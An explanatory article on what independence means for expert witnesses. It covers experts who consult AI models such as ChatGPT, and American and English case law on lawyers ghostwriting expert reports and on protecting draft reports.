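# Keeping expert judgment independent when experts consult AI models

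## What does independence of expert judgment mean?

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions because of their special knowledge. Most witnesses may tell a court only what they saw, heard or did. A surgeon, an engineer or an accountant may also explain what the facts mean, for instance that a faster operation would have saved a patient's leg, or that a valve burst because its design was flawed. Courts want such opinions to be independent, which for a long time mostly meant independent of the lawyers and clients who pay for them. Experts have now begun to consult AI models, and judges have to decide what independence requires of those who do.

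Suppose a patient sues a hospital for negligence, and two doctors give expert opinions for the hospital. One talks to the hospital's lawyer for an hour, then signs a report the lawyer wrote. The other uploads the patient's records to an AI model such as ChatGPT, asks whether the care met the proper standard, and signs the report it produces. Both doctors read their reports and found nothing to object to, but it is hard to know whether either would have reached the same view alone. Everyone in the courtroom knows the lawyer is trying to win for the hospital, whereas the AI model has no client and any bias it has is harder to see. The patient's own expert is also unlikely to ask the hospital's lawyer for help, but may well put the same question to the same AI model.

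The two situations have already occurred together at least once. *Expert Witness Survey 2025*, a poll by Bond Solon, a British firm that trains expert witnesses, included a question based on a client's experience, in which a solicitor had insisted on giving the expert an AI-generated draft report. Of the 525 experts who answered, 454 said they would refuse such an instruction and 71 said they would accept it. According to the Law Society Gazette, Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge who hears construction and technology cases, called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty". He also could not see how an expert could properly agree to it, even one who intended to discard the draft.

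### Who the experts are, and why the opinion has to be theirs

Usually each side in a lawsuit finds, instructs and pays its own expert through its lawyers. Sometimes the two sides share one, whom English lawyers call a single joint expert. Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*, reported the first estimate of how many expert witnesses work in the UK, which the consultancy White Space Strategy made for the Expert Witness Institute. About 7,500 of the 31,000 do the work regularly. Medical practitioners make up 40% of the total, and construction and building experts are the next largest group. More than three-quarters charge between £100 and £400 an hour, and nearly half make £50,000 or more a year from expert witness work. Only 12% do no other work.

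A party can also hire an expert only to advise it privately, and that adviser may be as partisan as the client likes. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) excludes advisers for this or a similar reason, and covers only independent experts whose evidence goes before a court or tribunal.

A court hears an expert because the judge or jury cannot work out the answer themselves, and for the same reason they cannot easily check the expert's answer. They therefore judge the witness, considering the expert's training and experience, how clearly the expert explains the steps from the facts to the conclusion, and how well the explanation stands up to cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness and looks for weak points. All of these clues concern a particular person. If a surgeon with thirty years in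 the operating theatre presents an opinion that somebody else formed, the surgeon's experience gives it undeserved weight, and cross-examination tests only how well the surgeon has learned the opinion.

The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, states the traditional expectation that expert reports are, "or ought to be", in the words of someone other than the lawyer. In remarks published by RICS, the surveyors' professional body, the barrister James McCreath warned experts against letting AI replace their own checking of the detail. "Because you are the expert, the court cares about what you think," he told them.

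### Four senses of independence

People who call an expert independent may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

*Own authorship* means that the expert wrote the report, or at least shaped its substance. Hardly anyone objects when a secretary types the report or a colleague corrects its grammar. One of Bond Solon's respondents has dyslexia and uses AI to produce a more detailed report, and several others have ChatGPT rephrase their paragraphs for clarity. Such help is compatible with own authorship as long as the substance does not change. A report is ghostwritten if someone other than the expert who signs it, usually a lawyer, wrote the substance. American judges have spent decades deciding how much help from a lawyer makes a report ghostwritten.

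*Own reasoning* means that the expert reached the opinion by thinking it through, and can explain and defend it unaided. The expert can still use assistants. Forensic accountants, who trace money for the courts, routinely rely on junior staff. AICPA & CIMA, an association of professional accountants, advises that the accountant who testifies must verify the juniors' work and understand how it feeds into the calculations behind the opinion. The accountant needs to do this because they will have to explain the opinion in the witness box.

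Whether an expert wrote the words of a report is a separate question from whether the expert formed the opinion in it. A doctor may study the records, reach a firm view and dictate it to a lawyer, who writes it up. The report is then largely in the lawyer's words, but it sets out what the doctor sincerely believes, and the doctor can defend every step. An expert can also take a conclusion and the reasons for it from an AI model and do no more than paraphrase them. This is harder to catch, because if the expert rewrites every sentence, comparing drafts or searching for copied text would turn up nothing. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who worked on the Civil Justice Council's reports on AI, had this sort of failure in mind when she warned experts in November 2026 about "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about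 AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she named the erosion of independent judgment as the key risk.

A doctor can read a ghostwritten report carefully and agree with it after real thought. But a reader who is checking for mistakes does less work than a writer who has to find the answer, and is unlikely to notice a question that the draft never raised. Writing the report oneself is probably best understood as evidence of having done the reasoning. A court can use this evidence because it can find out who wrote the report, even though it can't observe the expert's reasoning directly.

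*Impartiality* means that the opinion does not favour the interests of whoever pays or advises the expert. An expert may write every word and reason with great care, yet still favour the client by choosing the more helpful assumption whenever there is a choice. As the trainer Solon (2023) pointed out in *Expert witnesses*, the English rules make the expert's duty to help the court override any duty to the paying party, and every report must state that the expert understands that duty and has complied with it. The Law Society Gazette has nevertheless written of "hired guns", and of solicitors who year after year press experts to "improve" an opinion. In the 2025 survey, only 27 of the 525 experts (5%) chose pressure to change a report as their most common complaint about solicitors, but each expert could choose just one complaint, and a third chose late payment.

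An expert who uses AI can still be partisan. The manufacturer 3M hired an engineer to report on an explosion in Houston that killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. According to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, the engineer used ChatGPT to write significant portions of the report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) gives the fee for the 30-page report as $90,000, at $475 an hour. The engineer asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The report was not entirely the engineer's own work because ChatGPT supplied much of the text, and it was not impartial because the engineer had chosen the conclusion beforehand. It would have been no more impartial if the engineer had written every page without ChatGPT but with the same aim.

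*Independent error* is a different kind of independence because only a group of experts can have it. It means that when one expert is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose two toxicologists on opposite sides of a case look up the safe level of exposure to a solvent in the same handbook, which misprints it. Each writes their own report, reasons carefully and doesn't favour their client, yet both give the same wrong figure. Their agreement gives the court little evidence that the figure is right, because both took it from the same handbook.

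Such agreement would also be unusually persuasive. When experts hired by opposing sides agree on something, a judge has good reason to treat it as settled, and neither side's lawyer has much reason to cross-examine on it. A mistake that both experts share is therefore likely to escape the scrutiny that a mistake by one of them would get. Partisan experts are poor witnesses, but they offer some protection against this because each has a strong incentive to find the other's errors.

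Experts' errors were never fully independent. Doctors in the same specialty train on the same textbooks and read the same journals. Language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, may add to the overlap, because a few models serve many users and each has its own faults that affect its answers. The Civil Justice Council noted that these models reflect the errors and biases in their training data, and that such faults may be harder to spot than outright inventions. Working out how much sharing a model reduces the value of a second opinion requires both calculation and experiment.

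Whether an expert wrote the report, reasoned independently and is impartial affects whether a court should believe that expert. Whether experts' errors are independent affects how much more a court should believe a claim because several experts make it. A safeguard can help with one of these questions but not the other. For example, cross-examination may expose a witness who cannot explain the report, but two witnesses who rely on the same mistaken source and understand it well will both withstand it.

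### The American rules and the language models

Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which comes up repeatedly in disputes about expert independence, governs what each side must disclose before trial. It requires a retained expert, one hired for the case, to prepare and sign a written report. A doctor who only treated the patient need not supply a full report, according to guidance for lawyers from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, but the party must still disclose the doctor as a witness and summarise the opinions the court will hear. The other side may then question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition. If Rule 26 requires a report, the deposition must wait until the report has arrived.

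Under Rule 702 of the rules of evidence, a judge may admit an expert's opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a New York case in which a man sued after an axe head came off and struck him in the face. His expert had used ChatGPT to confirm a proposed alternative design. The defendant argued that this made the testimony unreliable, but the judge admitted it. Rule 26 mainly concerns whether the opinion is the expert's own work, while Rule 702 concerns the quality of the reasoning. Courts apply both rules to one witness at a time, so neither is much use against an error that several witnesses share.

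A language model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to produce more text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A prompt is the instruction or question that a user gives the model. Its wording shapes the answer, which is why the 3M engineer's prompts were so damaging.

Language models sometimes cite articles or court decisions that look real but do not exist. The best-known example from an expert is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which Stanford professor Jeff Hancock gave a declaration on the dangers of AI and deepfakes. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) recounts that Hancock had drafted it with a language model's help, and that it cited two articles that did not exist and misattributed a third. The court excluded the testimony. Fabricated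 citations have attracted much of the attention, probably because anyone with a library catalogue can prove them. They show that an expert failed to check the sources, but an expert who checks every reference may still have adopted the model's reasoning instead of forming an independent judgment.

### How many experts use AI

In Bond Solon's 2025 survey, which the Civil Justice Council's interim report relied on, 106 of 525 experts (20%) had used AI in their role as expert witnesses, up from 9.31% in the 2024 survey. The Law Society Gazette reported a figure of 8% for 2023, but that covered only the use of AI in producing reports. Seven in ten experts that year did not intend ever to use it for that purpose.

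The 20% figure needs careful interpretation. The respondents chose to answer an online questionnaire, 71% of them worked in medicine or healthcare, and "used AI" covered almost anything. Many of those who explained their answer had only checked grammar, run a Google search or converted a table from one format to another. A few went further. One drafts paragraphs of the report with ChatGPT. Another types bullet points from interviews with parents and has AI turn them into sentences, but does not use it for analysis. A third had tried AI to get through late documents quickly, but was not convinced it was an appropriate tool for experts. So the share who used AI for the substance of an opinion was probably well below 20% in September 2025. However, some experts who answered "no" will have used AI without thinking of it as AI, since search engines and word processors now have it built in.

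Experts' use of AI has very likely grown since. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026) gave 6 November 2026 as the expected date for the survey's next edition. Of the experts who responded in 2025, 89% thought they needed specific guidance on AI. The Civil Justice Council's final report of October 2026 partly met that need by recommending that experts declare their use of AI to the court, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reported.

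One expert who replied to the survey used ChatGPT as "a debating board", to challenge opinions and start new ideas, and never to create content. The usual worries about ghostwriting don't apply here, because the expert is still the author. But arguing with the model may have improved the expert's reasoning or steered it in a direction it would not otherwise have taken, and the finished report would look the same either way.

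## When has a lawyer written too much of an expert's report?

American judges were deciding how much of an expert's report someone else could write long before ChatGPT could draft one. Most of their decisions depend on six words in Rule 26, which since 1993 has called for a report "prepared and signed by the witness". A signature is easy to check, but judges have found it much harder to say what an expert must do to prepare a report.

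### What the rule asks for

Before 1993, lawyers often described an expert's evidence in their answers to the other side's written questions, and the descriptions tended to be vague. The report that replaced them must state every opinion the witness will give, the reasons for it, and the facts or data the witness considered. It must also list the witness's qualifications, recent court appearances and fee. The committee that drafted the change wrote in an accompanying note that the rule "does not preclude counsel from providing assistance to experts", and that some experts, "such as automobile mechanics", may need it. The report should still reflect the testimony the witness will give.

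Lawyers have good reason to take up this offer. In *Marek v. Moore*, magistrate judge Rushfelt (1997) observed that experts are busy with their own professions and may know nothing of Rule 26, yet a court can refuse to hear an opinion missing from the report. A careful lawyer will therefore want to help prepare almost every report.

The note doesn't specify how much help is too much. Judges have mostly relied on *Manning v. Crockett*, a 1999 Illinois decision that the federal judge Payne (2001) summarised in *Trigon Insurance v. United States*. The expert in *Manning* had signed a report that was "remarkably similar" to the complaint, the document in which the plaintiffs' lawyer had set out their case. The court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that no rule stopped an expert from adopting a complaint's exact language. It held that a lawyer could compile the list of the expert's earlier cases,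 or fine-tune the report with the expert so that it met the rule's requirements, but could not create the opinion "from whole cloth" and then offer it to the expert to sign. The expert had to "substantially participate" in preparing the report.

The *Manning* court nevertheless refused to strike the report, because the other side had not shown that the expert lacked significant personal involvement. Later judges have repeatedly quoted the decision when excluding experts, but the outcome in *Manning* suggests that ghostwriting is hard to prove unless the expert admits to it.

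### The doctor who agreed with the wording

Dr Stephen Paulding, a family doctor, did admit to it. Gregory and Rita Fox sued state and school officials in 2022 over Maine's vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. They complained that new students could attend for 90 days without their vaccinations, while children whose families had religious objections could not attend unvaccinated at all. Dr Paulding's report stated that the two groups posed the same risk of spreading disease over those 90 days.

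*Fox v. Makin*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, reproduces an exchange from July 2024 in which a lawyer for the state questioned the expert under oath. She asked whether he had talked to anyone in forming his opinion. He replied that the Foxes' lawyer, Stephen Whiting, had offered him the wording and he had agreed with it. Asked whether he had written it himself, he said, "Not specifically." She then asked whether Whiting had drafted the report, and he said yes.

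Whiting had also supplied all seventeen medical articles attached to the report. Dr Paulding first testified that he had not considered them, since he had not looked at them all in detail, and that he took them only as evidence of a disagreement about vaccinations. A few questions later he said he had considered every one. Apart from the articles, he had relied only on his years of experience.

The state's education commissioner argued that the report's conclusions were the same in substance as the allegations in the complaint, which the Foxes' lawyer had also drafted. Her motion put a sentence from the report next to one from the complaint, and the two match closely. Judge John Woodcock noted this argument but based his decision on Dr Paulding's own answers. Whiting had been able to question the doctor at the same deposition and had drawn out nothing to contradict them.

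Gregory Fox, who by then was representing himself, replied that the state had raised the problem too late, after the period for gathering evidence had closed. The judge pointed out that this period had ended only eleven days after the deposition. In March 2025 the judge excluded the testimony, finding an "obvious difference" between a lawyer who edits a report "for form or clarity" and one who writes it. He therefore did not need to decide whether the opinion was also unreliable or mere common sense, as the state contended.

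Dr Paulding may well have believed the report he signed. He called it "just common sense" that the reason a person is unvaccinated makes very little difference, and he probably didn't need a lawyer to persuade him of it. He might have been allowed to testify if the judge had asked only whether his opinion was sincere, but the judge treated who had prepared the report as a separate requirement.

### Who had the opinion first

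A lawyer can write nearly all of a report and stay within the rule if the expert has already told the lawyer what to write. The legal commentator Hoenig (2010) describes *Hoskins v. Gunn Trucking*, an Indiana case about a road accident, in *When Attorneys Ghostwrite Experts' Reports*. The injured woman's doctor, whom he calls Dr K, had never testified. The woman's lawyer met Dr K, wrote the report, then sent it to Dr K and invited her to change as much as she saw fit. A line-by-line comparison showed that the signed version was substantially similar to the lawyer's draft. Dr K had corrected the grammar, put in medical terms and added a passage about an earlier operation.

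The court did not bar the doctor, even though the facts look much like those in *Fox*. The lawyer explained that the opinions had come from Dr K at their meeting, before any drafting began. The court cared about "whose opinions and analysis the report contains", not who wrote it. It relied on *United States v. Kalymon* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a lawyer may put an expert's oral opinion into writing if the result reflects the expert's actual views.

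A ghostwriting objection failed for the same reason in a 2022 patent dispute between Munchkin and TOMY. According to Weintraub's *District Court Considers Acceptable Limits to Attorney Participation* (2022), TOMY's expert testified throughout his deposition that he had dictated his opinions to the company's lawyers, who typed them up and sent them back for him to edit. The judge thought this "toed the line" but would not exclude him for it, and instead excluded him because he kept arguing for readings of the patent that the court had already rejected.

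Judges usually know about these conversations only from the people who took part in them, and a meeting before the draft may have shaped the opinion. *Marek v. Moore* shows how a conversation with a lawyer can do this. Maynard Brazeal wrote his own report on a death that followed a physical confrontation, then discussed it by telephone with the lawyer who had hired him. The lawyer's staff retyped it with changes that Brazeal had authorised. Many were minor, such as commas. But the first version said the defendant's conduct "may have" led to the confrontation, and the second said it "probably" did.

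The law often requires an expert to say "probably". As Rushfelt noted, a court may refuse to admit an opinion that states only a possibility. He saw nothing wrong with a lawyer asking whether the stronger word was also accurate and the expert agreeing that it was, and he found the two versions alike in substance. This seems generous, because a lawyer who asks whether "probably" would be truthful also lets the expert know which answer would help the client. Rushfelt acknowledged that he did not know how closely his examples matched the actual conversation, and he left the defence to ask about it in cross-examination.

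### Sources, hours and edits

When an expert had no opinion before seeing a lawyer's draft, judges look at what the expert then did with the draft. Michael Justice, an engineer who ran a networking company, was to testify that a patent on an industrial control system was invalid. His side's lawyer wrote a 64-page report for him. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called this "a remarkable breach of ethics and protocol" in *Numatics, Inc. v. Balluff, Inc.* (2014).

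The defence replied that Justice had spent about eight hours with the lawyers, going over the report and correcting what did not reflect his views. But Justice described his changes as "fairly minor" and said that if he had been the author, he would have taken out "the legalness" and cut the report to five pages. One section copied a document in which the lawyers had earlier set out their case against the patent. The pictures, citations and prose were identical, down to the punctuation. Where the lawyers had written that their client "understands" something, the report had "I understand".

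Justice also spent fewer than 30 hours on the case, nearly half of them at the lawyers' office or on the way there. He spent two or three hours on 2,600 pages of testimony, a rate of at least 14 pages a minute, and said that the depositions "kind of blur together". The judge barred him from testifying as an expert at all, although the other side had asked only for two sections of the report to be struck.

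A party to the case can also write too much of an expert's report. In a Kentucky dispute about the management of a stallion, a defendant named Jones brought a draft report to a meeting, and the expert, Michael Hernon, brought his company's letterhead. Reeves (2014), in *James T. Scatuorchio Racing Stable, LLC v. Walmac Stud Management, LLC*, recounts that they reviewed the draft, printed it on the letterhead and signed it within 60 to 90 minutes. Hernon testified that 90% of the draft was unchanged. The report relied on the horse's co-ownership agreement and on an accounting survey of the industry, but Hernon saw neither until after his side had submitted the report. Judge Lawson later cited the case in *Numatics* and mistakenly attributed the draft to a lawyer.

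Hernon later swore that about half of the draft had changed, over five meetings. Reeves struck out this new evidence because it contradicted Hernon's deposition testimony and Hernon had no persuasive reason for the change. Reeves quoted an appeals court's remark that a deposition "is not a take home examination". If Hernon had given the second account first, he might have been allowed to testify. An expert's candour at the deposition can therefore decide whether they may testify, which gives a less honest witness some advantage.

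None of these facts settles a case alone. Dr K and Justice both made few changes, but only Dr K could testify. She had given her opinions before the lawyer wrote, so a draft that needed little correction could simply have been an accurate record of them. In Justice's case, the lack of corrections suggested that Justice had adopted the lawyer's opinions. No judge in these cases set a minimum number of hours. A short time counts against an expert mainly when the report lists far more reading than anyone could have done in that time.

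The choice of sources probably deserves more weight than edits or hours. Experts often have to work from documents that lawyers give them, because the lawyers hold the evidence in the case. But a doctor can search the medical literature on infectious disease independently, and one who reads only the articles a lawyer selected will miss the studies the lawyer left out. In *Fox*, the judge relied on two facts, who supplied the articles and who wrote the report.

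### Whether the expert can explain the report

A deposition can show whether an expert understands the report, as well as who wrote it. Justice's report described one part of the patent after another as "obvious", which in patent law is a ground for holding an invention unpatentable. When the other side questioned him, he could not give the elements of legal obviousness and conceded that he did not know the legal standards. Judge Lawson concluded that this undermined the claim that the conclusions were Justice's own, and that the testimony also failed Rule 702 because Justice could not apply principles he did not know to the facts.

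In *Batiste v. Lewis*, Feldman (2019) excluded a musicologist, Archie Milton, who had a similar problem. The New Orleans jazz musician Paul Batiste had accused the hip-hop duo Macklemore and Ryan Lewis of copying eleven of his songs, and Milton signed a 68-page report comparing the recordings. The judge found that Batiste had done the analysis himself, using computer programs that Milton did not have. Milton said that the two had "collaborated", but could not identify a part he had drafted. He also agreed that he could not verify the results independently without the programs.

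Feldman's test was whether somebody else had provided the substance of the opinions or only editorial help. He drew on an earlier Mississippi case, *Seahorn Investments v. Federal Insurance*, in which an engineer who had not been disclosed as a witness did the calculations and wrote the report. The expert who signed it had at most edited the engineer's work. Feldman contrasted both cases with *Zoch v. Daimler*, where a Texas court let an expert testify although a lawyer had drafted the report. That expert had taken notes, worked out the opinion in writing and discussed it with the lawyer.

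An expert who explains a report badly may still have prepared it. In *TQ Delta v. 2Wire* (2021), covered by IPDE, a blog about intellectual property litigation in Delaware, the defendant said that the other side's expert had contradicted some of his report's opinions at his deposition and evaded questions about others. Judge Andrews replied that this concerned a small part of the report at most. He might have excluded those opinions if the defendant had asked, but to exclude the whole report he wanted strong proof that the expert had in effect signed it "without looking at its contents".

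Taken literally, that standard would let in most of the experts whom other judges have excluded. Justice had looked at his report for hours, and Hernon for at least an hour. Judge Andrews also required "substantial input" from the expert, so he may not have meant that a glance would be enough. But the difference between the judges' standards shows how much the outcome can depend on which judge hears the case. Most of these rulings come from trial judges, who are not bound by each other's decisions. Judge Woodcock found little guidance from his appeals court, and Judge Feldman noted that his had not directly addressed ghostwriting.

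### Is a careful signature enough?

People often sign documents that others have drafted, and we hold them to what they sign. One could argue that a lawyer's draft likewise becomes the expert's own opinion if the expert reads it slowly, checks it, sincerely agrees with it and will have to defend it under oath. Some of the judges' language supports this argument. Rushfelt accepted changes that an expert had "freely authorized and adopted as his own", provided that the expert was not giving in to intimidation or trying to appease the lawyer.

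Courts have nevertheless mostly rejected the argument. Their simplest answer is that the rule requires the witness to prepare the report as well as sign it. The *Manning* court reasoned that the word "prepared" would have no effect if an expert could sign a report written entirely by counsel with no prior input from the expert. Rushfelt's remark is consistent with this, because Brazeal was adopting changes to a report he had already written.

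Commentators and later judges explain better than the wording does why it matters how much of the report a lawyer writes. Hoenig points out that experts want repeat business and referrals from the lawyers who hire them, so they may approve a lawyer's draft too hastily. In his view, an expert who adopts an opinion without any "intellectual grappling with the problem" is a mere conduit for the lawyer's conclusions. In a 1999 employment case that Payne discusses, an expert had included calculations to appease his client's lawyer, although he did not rely on them and would not have done so.

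Reeves's reason in the stallion case seems more convincing to me, and it applies even when the expert is neither careless nor greedy. Hernon would have presented Jones's opinions to the jury as expert opinions, and Jones would not have been cross-examined on them. Even if Hernon had read the draft carefully, the jury could not have learned from him why Jones wrote what he did.

The rule in *Manning* is easier to apply than a test of how hard the expert thought, but it will sometimes exclude the better-considered opinion. Suppose an expert receives a complete draft from a lawyer, spends forty hours testing every claim against the evidence, finds them all supported and signs the report almost unchanged. That expert has reasoned far more than one who dictates a hasty opinion. Yet the first report is at risk under *Manning* because the expert gave no input before the lawyer wrote it, while the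 second is probably safe.

### What happens to the evidence

Rule 37 bars a party from using an expert witness whose report breaks Rule 26, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. Exclusion can end a case that depends on expert evidence, so judges often look for a milder remedy. In *Hoskins* the court held that any breach was harmless, but ordered Dr K to answer questions about how the report was prepared. If the opinions turned out to be the lawyer's, the defendants could ask again to have her barred. FindLaw's *Failure to Prepare Report Ruled Harmless* describes another case, in which a lawyer had only sent a letter setting out what two medical examiners would say, and the examiners later swore affidavits adopting it. Rushfelt made Brazeal's side pay for a deposition that the other lawyer had broken off after learning that the report was unsigned.

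A judge can also admit the testimony and give it less weight, or leave the jury to do so. A New Jersey court wrote in 1989 that an expert who has adopted the lawyer's opinion "stands less tall before the jury" than one who has made a painstaking inquiry. This remedy works only if the jury learns that the opinion was the lawyer's, which can be difficult, as *Trigon* shows.

Trigon, a health insurer, was suing the United States for a tax refund. The government had hired a consulting firm, Analysis Group/Economics, which paid the government's expert witnesses and was extensively involved in drafting their reports. The firm and the experts then deleted many of the drafts and e-mails. Payne ordered a forensic search of their computers, which helped recover hundreds of messages and many drafts. It recovered none of the drafts that one witness, Dr Feldstein, had exchanged with the firm, only a few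 e-mails and fragments. In one he told the firm to "feel free to totally change" some rough material. In another the firm told him, in capital letters, not to work on the end of his report yet "because we are doing so".

Payne seriously doubted that Feldstein's opinions were his own. But Trigon had to prove ghostwriting, and on the surviving evidence it had not yet done so for any of the experts. Payne did not exclude the experts, because the case raised new questions under a tax statute that he thought no one could resolve without experts, and Trigon itself did not want the delay that would follow if the government started again with new ones. Instead, he said he would draw adverse inferences, meaning that he would assume the missing documents were unfavourable to the government when he judged the experts' testimony and credibility. He also barred the consultants from helping further to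 develop the expert evidence.

The eventual penalty was smaller than this suggested. In a later ruling on costs, *Trigon Insurance v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia awarded the insurer $179,725.70 and recorded that the adverse inferences "were not drawn". The government also won the case, because the insurer had failed to prove a reliable value for the contracts on which its refund depended (*Trigon Ins. Co. v. United States*, 2002).

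Payne called the missing drafts "invaluable" because they showed how the experts' opinions had developed and who had influenced them. Since 2010, draft protection has kept most such documents from the other side even when nobody deletes them.

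## How do courts limit influence that stops short of ghostwriting?

A lawyer can shape an expert's opinion without writing any of it. The lawyer in *Marek v. Moore* may only have needed to ask whether "probably" would be accurate. Other lawyers choose which documents the expert reads, mention what the client hopes to prove, or remark that a paragraph seems weak. A court can rarely tell what the expert would have concluded without the lawyer. For some years American federal courts dealt with this by letting the other side see the drafts and messages, but they largely stopped in 2010. English and Canadian courts rely more on telling experts that their first duty is to the court.

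### Why the federal courts closed the drafts

The 1993 version of Rule 26 required an expert's report to disclose the "data or other information" that the expert had considered. A note to the rule said that parties should no longer be able to withhold material they had given their experts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas later wrote that most courts had concluded that the other side could see everything that passed between the lawyer and the expert.

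Lawyers and experts soon found ways around this. *Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee* (Kravitz, 2009) described experts who took no notes, never wrote a draft, or used software to scrub old drafts from their computers. Some parties hired two experts, one to work out the opinions with the lawyers in private and another to testify. A party who could afford only one was at a disadvantage, and some of the best experts refused to work under these conditions.

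Kravitz, the federal judge who chaired the committee that proposed protecting experts' drafts, called its argument "profoundly practical". Lawyers spent much of their deposition time asking about drafts and almost never learned anything useful, so many agreed at the start of a case not to ask. New Jersey's courts already protected drafts. According to a committee of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, New Jersey lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants reported that they learned as much about experts' opinions as before.

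Nearly all of this evidence came from practising lawyers, who have an interest in keeping their conversations with experts private. Easton (2009), in *Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, was not surprised that New Jersey's lawyers liked the change. The lawyers were probably right that questions about drafts seldom turned up anything, but the same would be true if experts had learned to leave no drafts behind.

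### What the other side can still see

The amended rule protects every recorded draft of an expert's report and most communications between a retained expert and the lawyers for the party who hired them. The other side may see such communications only if they concern the expert's pay, identify facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, or identify assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on.

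Suppose a lawyer sends an engineer this e-mail: "I attach the maintenance logs. Please assume that someone inspected the valve in March. To me the logs show that the operator was careless, and I would open the report with that." The other side can find out that the logs came from the lawyer, even if the engineer read them and thought them unimportant. It can learn about the assumption of a March inspection only if the engineer's opinion relies on it. It normally won't see the e-mail's last sentence, which is most likely to have changed the opinion.

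The exception for pay is broad and includes any promise of further work if the case succeeds, because the committee wanted the other side to be able to investigate possible bias. Lawyers may also ask how the expert reached the opinion, which tests they ran, and which other explanations they considered or ignored. A party who wants a protected document must show a substantial need for it and no reasonable way of getting the equivalent elsewhere. The committee expected that few parties would be able to show this, and even when one does, the judge must keep the lawyer's own theories from the other side.

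### Did steering become invisible?

In November 2008, 37 legal academics urged the committee to drop the proposal. Leubsdorf, Simon and colleagues argued in *Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(4)* (2008) that even an honest expert is easily swayed, because the lawyer knows the case better at the outset, presents it in the client's favour, and lets slip which opinion would help. They also argued that people tend to respond to someone who asks for their help.

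The committee had judged questions about drafts by what they uncovered, but the academics thought the questions were useful mainly as a deterrent. They argued that an expert who expects to explain every change will write the report alone, and that a lawyer who expects the same questions will hesitate to suggest drastic changes. Some of them had been expert witnesses and recalled that their "backs were stiffened" by knowing that the other side could ask. They also thought it odd to reward evasion by barring the questions. Courts still let the other side see an employer's files, even though an employer who plans to dismiss someone may be careful about what goes in them.

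Easton was more worried about how juries would compare experts. One lawyer may send an expert all the relevant evidence and wait for an opinion, while the opposing lawyer sends selected documents and rewrites their expert's report. If the jury can't find out about this, the second lawyer faces no consequences. Easton doubted that cross-examination would reveal it, because trial lawyers learn never to ask a question in court unless they already know the answer, and they would no longer get the answer beforehand.

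Joseph (2008), a New York litigator, replied in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure 26 and 56* that the academics had missed the point, because an opinion's validity matters, not its source. He pointed out that the other side could still see the facts and assumptions a lawyer had supplied, and that the opinion would still have to pass Rule 702. In one Chicago case, a judge had found an opinion unreliable because the expert had worked from the lawyer's summaries of testimony. Joseph also thought privacy would make experts more independent, because an expert is more likely to tell a lawyer that the case has a serious weakness if the other side can't read the remark aloud to a jury.

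Joseph's argument is strongest when a court can check the opinion directly, for example by having another engineer repeat a calculation. It is weaker when the question is whether a surgeon took reasonable care, because two competent doctors may disagree and the judge has to decide partly by how much to trust each of them. In such cases, where an opinion came from is some of the best evidence of whether it is right.

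The other side can sometimes show that a lawyer drafted an expert's report, although the academics predicted that it would have no chance to do so. In *Numatics*, *Batiste* and *Fox*, which all came after 2010, the expert's own answers under oath did much to reveal who had done the work. But those were extreme cases with frank witnesses. If a lawyer suggests a dozen small changes, all in the client's favour, and the expert sincerely accepts them, the other side will probably never know.

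### The expert's own notes

The protection for draft reports and communications with lawyers exists for the lawyers' benefit, and it often does not cover the expert's private work. In *Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2011), a South Korean university sued Yale for wrongly confirming that a professor it had hired held a Yale doctorate. One side asked for the notes of the other side's expert, and the court ordered their release. Mainland (2021), in *Rule 26 Amendments*, explains that the notes were neither a draft of the report nor a communication with a lawyer. Another part of the rule might have protected them if they had recorded a lawyer's thinking, but they did not.

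Three federal appeals courts reached similar conclusions when the Republic of Ecuador asked for documents from experts who had worked for the oil company Chevron. Judge Hull described how one expert, Dr Robert Hinchee, had kept personal notes and exchanged e-mails with a group that was mostly Chevron's other experts. According to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Eleventh Circuit Clarifies Fed. R. Civ. P. 26 Protection*, the Eleventh Circuit required experts to hand over everything they had considered except the lawyers' core opinions about the case. The Tenth Circuit (2013) quoted a magistrate judge's view that Rule 26 protects the thinking of a party's attorney, "not its expert". In *Republic of Ecuador v. Mackay* (Callahan, 2014), the Ninth Circuit likewise held that the amendments to Rule 26 had not fundamentally changed the protection for experts' materials.

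A note can be hard to tell from a draft. In a lawsuit over a hernia mesh, Dr Tamas Nagy spent two days examining the manufacturer's slides of animal tissue, photographing them and recording what he saw on score sheets. The patient's lawyers said he would give no opinion based on that review, but he later returned as a witness about the same slides. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio rejected the argument that the score sheets were drafts, because nothing suggested he had made them for a report (*In re Davol, Inc./C.R. Bard, Inc., Polypropylene Hernia Mesh Products Liability Litigation*, 2021). The patient's lawyers also argued that he had used them only as a private adviser, but the judge thought it unrealistic to expect an expert to separate what he had learned as an adviser from what he later knew as a witness.

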